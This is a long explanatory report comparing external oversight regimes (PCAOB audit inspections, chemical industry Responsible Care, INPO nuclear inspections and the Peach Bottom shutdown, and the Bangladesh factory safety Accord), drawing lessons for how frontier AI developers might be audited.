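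Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which had hidden large debts and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Around the same time, its competitor Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a clean peer review. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

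Congress responded to Enron and to the accounting fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (2026). The board, set up by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, oversees it. Auditors no longer choose or pay their own inspectors, although companies still choose and pay their auditors. A fee on public companies and brokers provides $306 million of the PCAOB's $362.1 million budget for 2026, according to the SEC (2026).

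### How the PCAOB inspects

The PCAOB annually inspects audit firms with at least 100 public-company clients, and inspects those with fewer at least once every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Part I.A of the public inspection report lists the audits with serious gaps in evidence, and the deficiency rate that newspapers quote is the percentage of inspected audits listed there.

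PCAOB inspections are closer to the rechecks in Gujarat than to accreditation, since inspectors review individual audits and judge whether the auditor's conclusion was justified. However, they reread the auditor's evidence and don't usually collect their own. A Part I.A finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

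The PCAOB at first keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls confidential. If the firm has not fixed the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months, the PCAOB publishes the criticisms, as it did in two reports in September 2026. This gives firms a reason to fix the problems, but investors don't know about them for a year.

Firms can dispute findings before publication. They have 30 days to challenge a draft with the board, and another 30 to ask the SEC to review the final version. The process is secret, so outsiders see only the findings that remain afterward.

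### The 2025 deficiency rates

The PCAOB's latest reports on the six largest audit firms came out on 13 August 2026 and cover inspections done in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives a combined deficiency rate of 8 percent for the four biggest firms, down from 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2023. Deloitte and EY had 5 percent each, PwC 9 percent and KPMG 13 percent. The other two firms, Grant Thornton and BDO, had 33 and 34 percent. Results were worse in smaller parts of the market, such as brokerage audits, where inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the audits they examined in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

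The fall among the Big Four may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that a drop this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. By then the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The 2024 reports on the four firms all had the same date, but the new ones were spread over nine weeks. From this, the post speculates that some firms might have persuaded the board to remove findings. The firms may have improved, and inspectors were still finding faults at Grant Thornton and BDO. But because firms' challenges to findings are secret, investors cannot tell better audits from softer inspections.

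The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY (SEC, 2026). In *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*, he said that inspections would put more emphasis on firms' quality systems and use reviews of individual audits to validate them. The PCAOB would then work more like an accreditor and check the quality of particular audits less directly. A new quality-control standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

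### The PCAOB's legal position

The PCAOB has survived challenges in court and in Congress. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Sarbanes-Oxley gave the board's members too much protection from removal, but it allowed the board to continue, as The Accountant reported. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision.

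Accountants facing discipline are now suing the PCAOB. NCLA's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed for two of them, asks a federal court in Washington to stop the board's proceedings as unconstitutional. It challenges the board's funding, the appointment and removal of its members, and its power to try cases itself. The Trump administration has defended the board in court (Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025)). An appeals court ruled in June 2026, but only on whether one accountant could sue anonymously (King & Spalding's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge* (2026)). Three accountants based in Southeast Asia filed another suit in November.

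The PCAOB can therefore still inspect and punish, but it is punishing less. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). Its board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which would be another cut and still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

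### Why company-paid audits persist

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. If company-paid audits were worthless, one might expect investors and regulators to have abandoned them long ago.

There are good reasons to think they are useful in finance. A financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so a new auditor every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues accept this and suggest longer assignments for such cases. A few large firms with famous names also have a lot to lose, as Andersen did. Even in Gujarat, a separate study by the same researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. The audit industry's own body, the Center for Audit Quality (2026), counted only one corrected set of accounts among the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms. The people who hire auditors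 also seem to care about quality. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and they described inspection reports as important in judging their auditors (Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*).

But an audit system can last without being informative. Gujarat's had been running for more than a decade when the experiment began, because the law required audits and they cost the plants little. The low number of corrected accounts is also weak evidence that audits work, since companies only correct errors that somebody has found. The interviews suggest that company-paid audits work better when an outsider inspects the auditors and publishes the results, which strengthens the case for the PCAOB more than the case for leaving the market alone.

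False financial audits are also easier to detect than many other false audits. A company that invents profits eventually runs out of cash, and then investors, prosecutors and journalists go back to the auditor's opinion, but investigators may never trace a polluted river to one false reading. A skipped safety test at an AI developer could stay hidden just as easily unless an accident or an employee revealed it, so an AI auditor would have less reason to fear exposure than Andersen had.

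AI assessors currently get their funding from philanthropy and from the companies they assess, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists alternatives, including payment by insurers, a regulator-run pool or an industry levy, but recommends none of them yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work. It does propose a PCAOB-style overseer for AI auditors. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, which would take the choice away from the developer, as Gujarat's experiment took it away from the plants.

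## Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

The chemical and nuclear power industries both set out to regulate themselves after disasters that hurt the reputation of every company in the industry. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and nuclear operators responded by setting up their own inspection body. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry then wrote a code and trusted its members to follow it.

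### The Responsible Care code

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association for chemical companies, launched the Responsible Care code in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Polls also found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

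Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which consisted of ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. The practices set out what companies should do but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

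Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the findings, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check them. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

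### Clubs and free riders

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash describe voluntary programmes as clubs. Members do more than the law requires, and in return they share a good reputation that non-members cannot claim. A club can fail because too few companies see a reason to join, or because members benefit from the reputation without meeting the club's requirements.

Responsible Care was vulnerable to both problems. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade association codes, notes that companies can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. Because the public saw all chemical companies as alike, a company that cleaned up also improved its competitors' reputations.

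Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $1 million on cutting emissions, and that this improves the industry's reputation in a way worth $3 million to all its companies together. A company with 2 percent of the industry's sales would get back about $60,000 and lose $940,000. A company with 40 percent would get back $1.2 million, so it would gain even if no other company did anything. King and Lenox's data fit this reasoning, since larger companies and those with better-known names were more likely to be members.

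But companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme could help these companies hide their poor performance, because a shared label makes clean and dirty companies harder to tell apart. Membership could also help a company defend itself in a lawsuit after an accident, since it could say that it had followed accepted practice.

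### What happened to members' pollution

Only a separate law made it possible for outsiders to test whether the code worked. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them plant by plant. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

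They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than those of comparable non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes. King and Lenox also estimated that the yearly rate of reduction in total emissions, weighted by toxicity, rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members after the programme began and by about 2 for members.

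In a test that controlled for fixed differences between companies, members still did worse on the yearly scores, but the gap could have been due to chance. The test had limited statistical power because it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies did. It is therefore safer to conclude from the study that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

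The companies that join a programme may also differ from the rest in ways that no dataset records. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For instance, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join Responsible Care, but would not in itself reduce pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana. The two researchers then estimated the programme's effect from the variation in membership that these factors predict.

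The sample covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care emitted 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of reductions.

The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. A working paper from the same project, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution per employee at 2,735 plants. It found no average difference in most versions of the analysis and a 7 to 9 percent increase in air pollution in several. The method also assumes that lessons do not spread between plants, so the estimate would be off if, for example, Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana. Neither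 paper found that the code reduced pollution on average.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership did improve their safety record. One likely reason is that a company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. The gain from neglecting accident prevention (G in p × C > G) was therefore already small, so even a weak code may have helped.

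### Certification from 2005

The industry changed the programme after this criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to King and Lenox's research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and introduced third-party verification for security. From 2005, every participant had to obtain third-party certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents in the industry.

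King takes some credit for the reform in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing a federal government report that said his work with Lenox played a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". He also lists features that effective programmes tend to share, including impartial checks on compliance and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

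The two pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they do not show whether certification helped, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limited their warning to programmes without it. Certification may not help much, because it covers a company's management system, so a plant with high emissions can pass. Companies also hire their own certifiers, as PIP did.

### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. All companies that operate nuclear power plants in the United States are members and jointly fund it. A utility cannot choose a more lenient inspector, just as an audit firm cannot choose an overseer other than the PCAOB.

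INPO keeps its reports confidential, but some became public because of trouble at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. The utility's president, Austin, sent the federal regulator a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the utility's board (Austin 1988). The letter and its attachments describe INPO's inspections in detail.

INPO writes its own standards, which it calls performance objectives. One requires managers to monitor the work at the station and use what they see to improve it. An inspection team, which includes staff from other utilities, watches people work, examines the equipment and compares its findings with those of earlier visits. At the end, the team meets the utility's chief executive. INPO also gives the plant an overall grade, with 5 the worst. It inspects plants with poor grades again sooner and makes shorter "progress check"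 visits in between.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, describes an annual meeting at which chief executives saw INPO's grades for one another's plants. The public does not see these grades. Confidentiality may encourage plant staff to speak openly to inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the grades are honest.

One outsider, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer of nuclear utilities, did receive the reports. It insured Philadelphia Electric on the condition that INPO send it every evaluation of the company's reactors, and the utility instructed INPO to do so in November 1984. The insurer therefore learned about bad findings and could in principle respond by changing the terms of its cover, a role that some proposals would give to insurers of AI developers.

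INPO's oversight is backed by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can fine their owners or order a shutdown. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO does not normally pass its assessments to the NRC, but King and Lenox report that it had done so twice, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered it to close.

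### The Peach Bottom shutdown

Pate's letter shows that INPO knew Peach Bottom was in trouble more than two years before the NRC closed it. In December 1984 inspectors found declining performance and told the chief executive they were worried about standards, supervision and the plant's "culture". A year later they rated the plant 5. In January 1986 Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low", and in April he went to Philadelphia to see him.

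In June 1986 the NRC fined Philadelphia Electric $200,000 over errors by four licensed operators, and criticised the operations staff for ignoring procedures and being complacent. The company drew up an improvement plan in 1985 and a more comprehensive one in 1986. INPO inspected again in October 1986 and raised the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down both of the plant's working reactors after confirming reports that operators had at times left the control room area unattended, slept on shift and played video games (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). One person later told the company's investigators that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion.

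The NRC learned of this from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired in late 1986 and assigned to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers first told the utility's managers, who did nothing effective, and then went to the NRC. Operators were unlikely to nap in front of visiting inspectors, but they did in front of colleagues who were there every night. As at PIP, scheduled visits missed the worst misconduct. Unlike PIP's auditors, though, INPO's inspectors had found the underlying problem, that managers tolerated low standards, and had told the people in charge.

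INPO's access also had limits. In December 1987 the utility refused to let it see the internal investigation into the sleeping. The utility agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts", and then let one INPO manager read the file at its headquarters. The file showed more widespread misconduct than the utility had admitted.

By then INPO had bypassed the chief executive and gone to the board. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but its effects would probably not last, because nothing had changed at headquarters. In September the plant got another 5. In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed senior managers for it. He asked the company to show the letter to the NRC, the insurer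 and the utilities that owned shares in the plant.

Austin resigned five days after sending the letter to the NRC, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The chief executive retired in April. The chronology attributes both departures to INPO's criticism, but the reactors had been shut for most of a year by then, which would have put pressure on any management. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989.

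In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million. The shutdown cost far more, between $250 million and $300 million by the estimates in the chronology, mostly for electricity that the company had to buy elsewhere. In the inequality p × C > G, C was large because the NRC had the power to keep the reactors closed. Before the shutdown, INPO could only embarrass and advise the company, which did not change its behaviour. Pate's 31-point history of the case records no action by the insurer.

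If Peach Bottom was one of the two cases that King and Lenox mention, the NRC acted first and INPO's disclosure came ten months later. INPO mainly made it harder for the company to blame the affair on a few operators. The NRC had independently reached a similar view, and rejected the company's account at a public meeting in September 1987.

Three Mile Island Alert records that in September 1988 Pennsylvania's governor ordered the company and INPO to release their files, and that the company appealed. The state got access to confidential material only in February 1989, after reaching an agreement with the company.

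### Promises under a regulator's eye

Peach Bottom is a single plant, but Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, companies that report their own violations and promise to monitor themselves in future can have some penalties reduced or waived. Short and Toffel examined which of them then improved.

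Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, but those that made it under an explicit threat of punishment did not improve. Short explained in *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that a threat turns a question of honesty into "a cat-and-mouse game".

The facilities that promised under threat may have been worse from the start, since regulators presumably threaten companies they already distrust, so this doesn't necessarily mean that threats backfire. Short and Toffel found that companies with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Their companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, is consistent with this. Facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence for this came only from those with clean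 records.

Philadelphia Electric fits that pattern, since it had made several improvement plans and carried out none of them well enough to satisfy INPO. But a shutdown order did make it change, so Short and Toffel's finding about threats does not mean that a company with a poor record will reform without a threat. They conclude that self-regulation cannot replace conventional enforcement.

### Whether shared risk explains the difference

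Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the usual explanation of why nuclear operators accepted INPO. After Three Mile Island, each utility knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved.

Chemical companies also shared a risk after Bhopal, when the public blamed the whole industry, but Responsible Care members did not improve faster than non-members. Shared risk may explain why an industry sets up a programme, but not why individual companies follow it. Philadelphia Electric had as much to lose from an accident as any other utility, but its managers spent years disputing INPO's findings.

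King and Lenox also point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, that government regulation reduced competition between them, and that the NRC could punish companies that took advantage of the others. They add that pollution harms a chemical company only through the industry's reputation, so a trade association can protect its members by improving public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

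King and Lenox cite Rees's view that INPO greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but its effect is hard to measure because all the operators joined, leaving no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger gave this as a reason for studying chemicals, where some companies stayed out. There is therefore statistical evidence that a weak code failed, but the evidence that a strong one succeeded comes mostly from case studies.

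Advanced AI shares features with both industries. Stein and colleagues group its most safety-critical tests with audits in nuclear power and aviation, and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in them. They think this could require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. As in the nuclear industry, there are few frontier developers. But they compete hard for the same customers, and by King and Lenox's reasoning this makes them more tempted to break their promises, even if a competitor's accident would hurt them too.

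## The Bangladesh factory safety accord

Clothing brands that buy from factories in Pakistan and Bangladesh also policed themselves for years, mostly by sending auditors to their suppliers. After deadly disasters in factories that had passed such audits, many brands signed a contract that lets trade unions take them to arbitration, though no treaty or new statute required them to sign.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

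SA8000 is a voluntary standard for working conditions, including safety, child labour and minimum wages. According to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*, it belongs to Social Accountability International, a New York non-profit that gets much of its money from corporations. A separate agency, SAAS, accredits the certifiers.

On 20 August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA issued an SA8000 certificate to Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*). The factory made jeans for the German discounter KiK. On 11 September a fire trapped hundreds of workers in a building with barred windows and one open exit. Counts of the dead range from just over 250 to nearly 300.

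The two inspectors who had visited the factory worked for a RINA subcontractor in Pakistan, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups. In *Fire kills 286*, Deborah Lucchetti of the campaign's Italian branch said that the certification system had badly failed workers, and accused Social Accountability International of hiding behind a "veil of secrecy".

RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard during its two-stage audit and that conditions changed in the roughly two months before the fire. This may be true of the exits, since a manager can lock a door after the auditors leave, but it is harder to believe of the bars on the windows. RINA says it cannot release the audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check its account.

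As in the PIP case, the bodies overseeing the certifier investigated only after the harm had occurred. Social Accountability International suspended its work with RINA in Pakistan. In 2018, survivors' groups filed a complaint in Italy under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. RINA refused to sign the resulting mediation agreement, which would have provided payments to the families and required RINA to improve its audits (Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*).

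### Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. PRI's *Just a respite* (2021) reports that a government committee blamed poor construction and overly heavy equipment.

The Clean Clothes Campaign says auditing companies had declared factories in the building safe. It names TÜV Rheinland (PIP's certifier), Bureau Veritas and RINA among the auditors involved in this collapse, the Karachi fire and a fire at Tazreen in Bangladesh that killed more than 112 workers in November 2012. Auditors checking working conditions would not normally test whether a building's columns can carry the weight of the machines.

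Kalpona Akter, who leads a Bangladeshi garment workers' union, told PRI that unions wanted a legally binding agreement because "self-monitoring has failed to make our workers' lives safer".

### What the brands signed

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was written less than three weeks after the collapse. Its first signatories were 40 brands, the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 about 220 brands had signed. Factory owners did not sign, so the contract affected them only through their customers.

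Each brand promised to make its suppliers accept inspections and meet mandatory deadlines for the repairs that inspectors ordered. Factories that together made at least about 30 percent of the brand's Bangladeshi output got inspections, repairs and safety training. A second group got inspections and repairs without the training, and the two groups together had to make at least about 65 percent of the output. The remaining suppliers got an initial inspection, and any found to be high-risk also had to make repairs.

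A steering committee ran the programme, with three seats for brands, three for unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The committee hired and paid a chief safety inspector, who could not also work for a company, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of incompetence or wrongdoing. The inspector applied international or national safety standards. A brand could submit its own inspections, but the Accord's staff still had to visit every factory at least once.

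Within two weeks of a visit, the inspector had to send a report to the factory's managers and safety committee, any union representatives there, the brands and the steering committee. The report had to be published within six weeks. The Accord also published a list of all the factories, but kept secret which brands bought from each one.

The brands funded the inspections in proportion to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. Factories did not choose or pay their inspectors, which removed the main incentive that had distorted audits in Gujarat.

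Factories had to arrange the repairs, but Article 22 obliged brands to negotiate prices that made repairs affordable, or to help in another way, such as with loans. Brands also had to keep up orders from their main suppliers for two years, as long as this was commercially viable. Workers kept their jobs and pay for up to six months while a factory closed for repairs. If a factory refused to cooperate, Article 21 required the brand to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

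Under Article 5, a union could complain to the steering committee that a brand had broken its promises. The committee had 21 days to decide, and either side could then go to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on arbitration awards. Brands therefore made their promises voluntarily, but courts could then enforce them under existing law. An AI developer could give an outside body the same right by contract, though that body would need a reason to use it, as the unions had.

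### Why a factory would pay for repairs

As an invented example, suppose a factory sells $5 million of clothes a year at a profit of 4 percent and needs $600,000 of repairs. If one brand that buys a tenth of its output leaves, the factory loses $20,000 of profit a year, or $100,000 over five years, which is less than the repairs would cost. If brands that buy 70 percent of its output all leave, it loses $700,000 over five years, and making the repairs becomes cheaper.

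A shared inspector makes the second outcome more likely, because every signatory acts on the same findings. If the brands pay half the repair bill, the factory saves only $300,000 by refusing to make the repairs, and the threat of losing their orders works once signatories buy more than 30 percent of its output. But a factory that can easily replace the signatories with brands outside the Accord has much less to lose.

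### The two arbitrations

The unions used Article 5 against two global fashion brands, in July and October 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) sets out the history of both cases. The court is an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague that administers arbitrations.

The unions alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers repair their factories on time and had not negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable. They asked the tribunal to order the first brand to put repair costs in escrow and give workers hazard pay, and asked for similar measures against the other. Both brands strongly denied breaking the Accord.

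The steering committee had already failed to agree on either complaint. In one case, all three union representatives found that the complaint had merit and all three brand representatives found that it did not. The brands argued that the unions could not appeal because the committee had made no decision. If the tribunal had agreed, the brand representatives could have blocked arbitration by voting together, unless the chair broke the tie.

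The tribunal rejected the objection in *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). It found that the Accord did not require a decision to take any particular form, and that a 21-day limit did not suggest a long written procedure. It also found a genuine public interest in the Accord. But it kept the brands' names confidential, partly because the Accord protected some information about them, so shoppers and investors could not punish either brand.

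Both cases settled before the hearing planned for March 2018, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the brands had broken their promises. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*. The unions did not disclose the amount of the other settlement when they announced it. In IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018), the unions said the brands had met all the terms, including paying more than $2.3 million towards repairs.

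Enforcement was slow and expensive. The unions paid €150,000 in initial deposits alone, and two years passed between the first filing and the end of the cases. An arbitration scholar had criticised the drafting of Article 5 in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2013). The brands also called the article potentially unworkable, and agreed to arbitration rules for these disputes only. Later versions name The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and the International Accord (2023) provides for one arbitrator instead of three, which should make a case cheaper.

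### Inspections and repairs

By 30 September 2026 the Bangladesh programme had carried out 76,804 inspections and recorded 297,126 safety findings, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The programme covered 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, and the average rate of repair was 81 percent.

That average hides large differences between hazards. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) separates repairs that its inspectors have confirmed from those that factories say are ready for checking. (The council now runs the inspections in Bangladesh.) These are the figures for 30 June 2026:

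| Hazard | Confirmed as repaired | Confirmed or awaiting a check |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical safety | 92% | 95% |
| Escape routes | 75% | 89% |
| Structural strengthening | 74% | 79% |
| Fire alarms and detection | 55% | 66% |
| Fire suppression | 52% | 63% |
| Boilers | 13% | 73% |

Some of the shortfall comes from newly discovered hazards and factories that joined recently. Regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025. The council confirmed repairs to 51 percent of the 641 boilers known to have critical defects. Another 36 percent had been shut down temporarily and 13 percent permanently, so none of these boilers was still running without repairs.

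These are the programme's own figures, and they measure repairs rather than accidents. They show that factories fixed many hazards that earlier audits had missed or tolerated. Estimating how many deaths this prevented would require comparing covered factories with similar ones outside the programme, as King and Lenox did with chemical plants.

### The rival Alliance

Walmart and Gap did not sign the Accord. Gap had taken part in talks on an earlier version, but announced in October 2012 that it would run its own programme, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. Boston Global Forum's *Workplace Safety In Bangladesh (B)* says that some companies feared lawsuits if they signed a binding contract.

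In July 2013 Gap, Walmart and other North American retailers founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which ran until the end of 2018. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published the results and cut off suppliers that would not make repairs. But unlike the Accord, it had no union as a party, so workers' representatives had no right to take a member company to arbitration for neglecting its own duties.

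Comparing their repair rates would not show how much this difference mattered, because many factories supplied members of both.

### Costs, control and the handover

Factory owners pay much of the cost of repairs, and they can do little if a customer refuses to pay more. During the dispute over a 36 percent rise in Bangladesh's minimum wage in November 2026, one owner said of the brands, "We cannot force them to pay more", according to Ajker Patrika's *Wages Up, Questions Remain*. The owners' association, the BGMEA, said buyers had moved confirmed orders worth $254 million to other countries.

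The Accord's Article 22 and its successors address this problem, and the 2016 cases showed that unions would use them. But the protection depends on someone making a complaint, and a supplier that reports a customer for paying too little risks losing its orders.

Another question was why foreign brands and unions should oversee Bangladeshi factories. Under the 2018 version of the Accord, a national regulator was to take over the work. Instead, in May 2019 the steering committee and the BGMEA agreed to create the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners are equally represented on its board.

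This gave Bangladeshis more control, but it also gave the inspected factories a say over their inspector. Factory owners' share of the council's running costs rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Agreement on Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* (2023). Because the owners pay collectively, no factory can hire a more lenient inspector, but the industry as a whole could press for softer inspections.

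The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, pointed out that the council cannot legally force brands to stop buying from unsafe factories. The international agreement between brands and unions can still legally require them to stop. Its secretariat monitors whether brands cut off failing suppliers, and its steering committee can withdraw support from the council.

### Renewal

A brand can leave when its contract ends. Hugo Boss did not renew its membership of the Accord's newer programme in Pakistan in January 2026. No arbitrator could have made it return, so unions and campaigners had to rely on public protest, pointing to blocked exits at its suppliers. The company now plans to rejoin in January 2027, according to Textalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026).

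In September 2026 the International Accord announced that it had 300 signatory brands, the most so far. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan. The framework agreement renews automatically until the end of 2029 unless a party gave notice at least 90 days before 31 December 2026.

The Bangladesh agreement, which covers most of the factories, expires on the same date and has no such clause. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) reported that signatories were preparing talks on renewing it. In 2021 the parties agreed a three-month extension at the last minute to keep an earlier version from lapsing. The next agreement took effect that September with 77 brands, compared with at least 190 that had signed in 2018, though over 175 had joined within a year.

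## Civil plutonium declarations and aviation incident reports

Unlike the Bangladesh Accord, whose inspectors visited every factory, some reporting regimes have no inspectors and rely on what people declare. For example, nine governments have promised to publish how much civil plutonium they hold, and American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA.

### The 1997 plutonium guidelines

Nuclear reactors produce plutonium in their fuel. Some countries separate it from the spent fuel to use it again, but separated plutonium can also go into a bomb. In 1997 Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted a common set of Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium. Instead of signing a treaty, each government sent a diplomatic note describing policies it had "decided to adopt" to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which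 inspects civil nuclear material around the world. The agency circulated the notes as document INFCIRC/549, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998).

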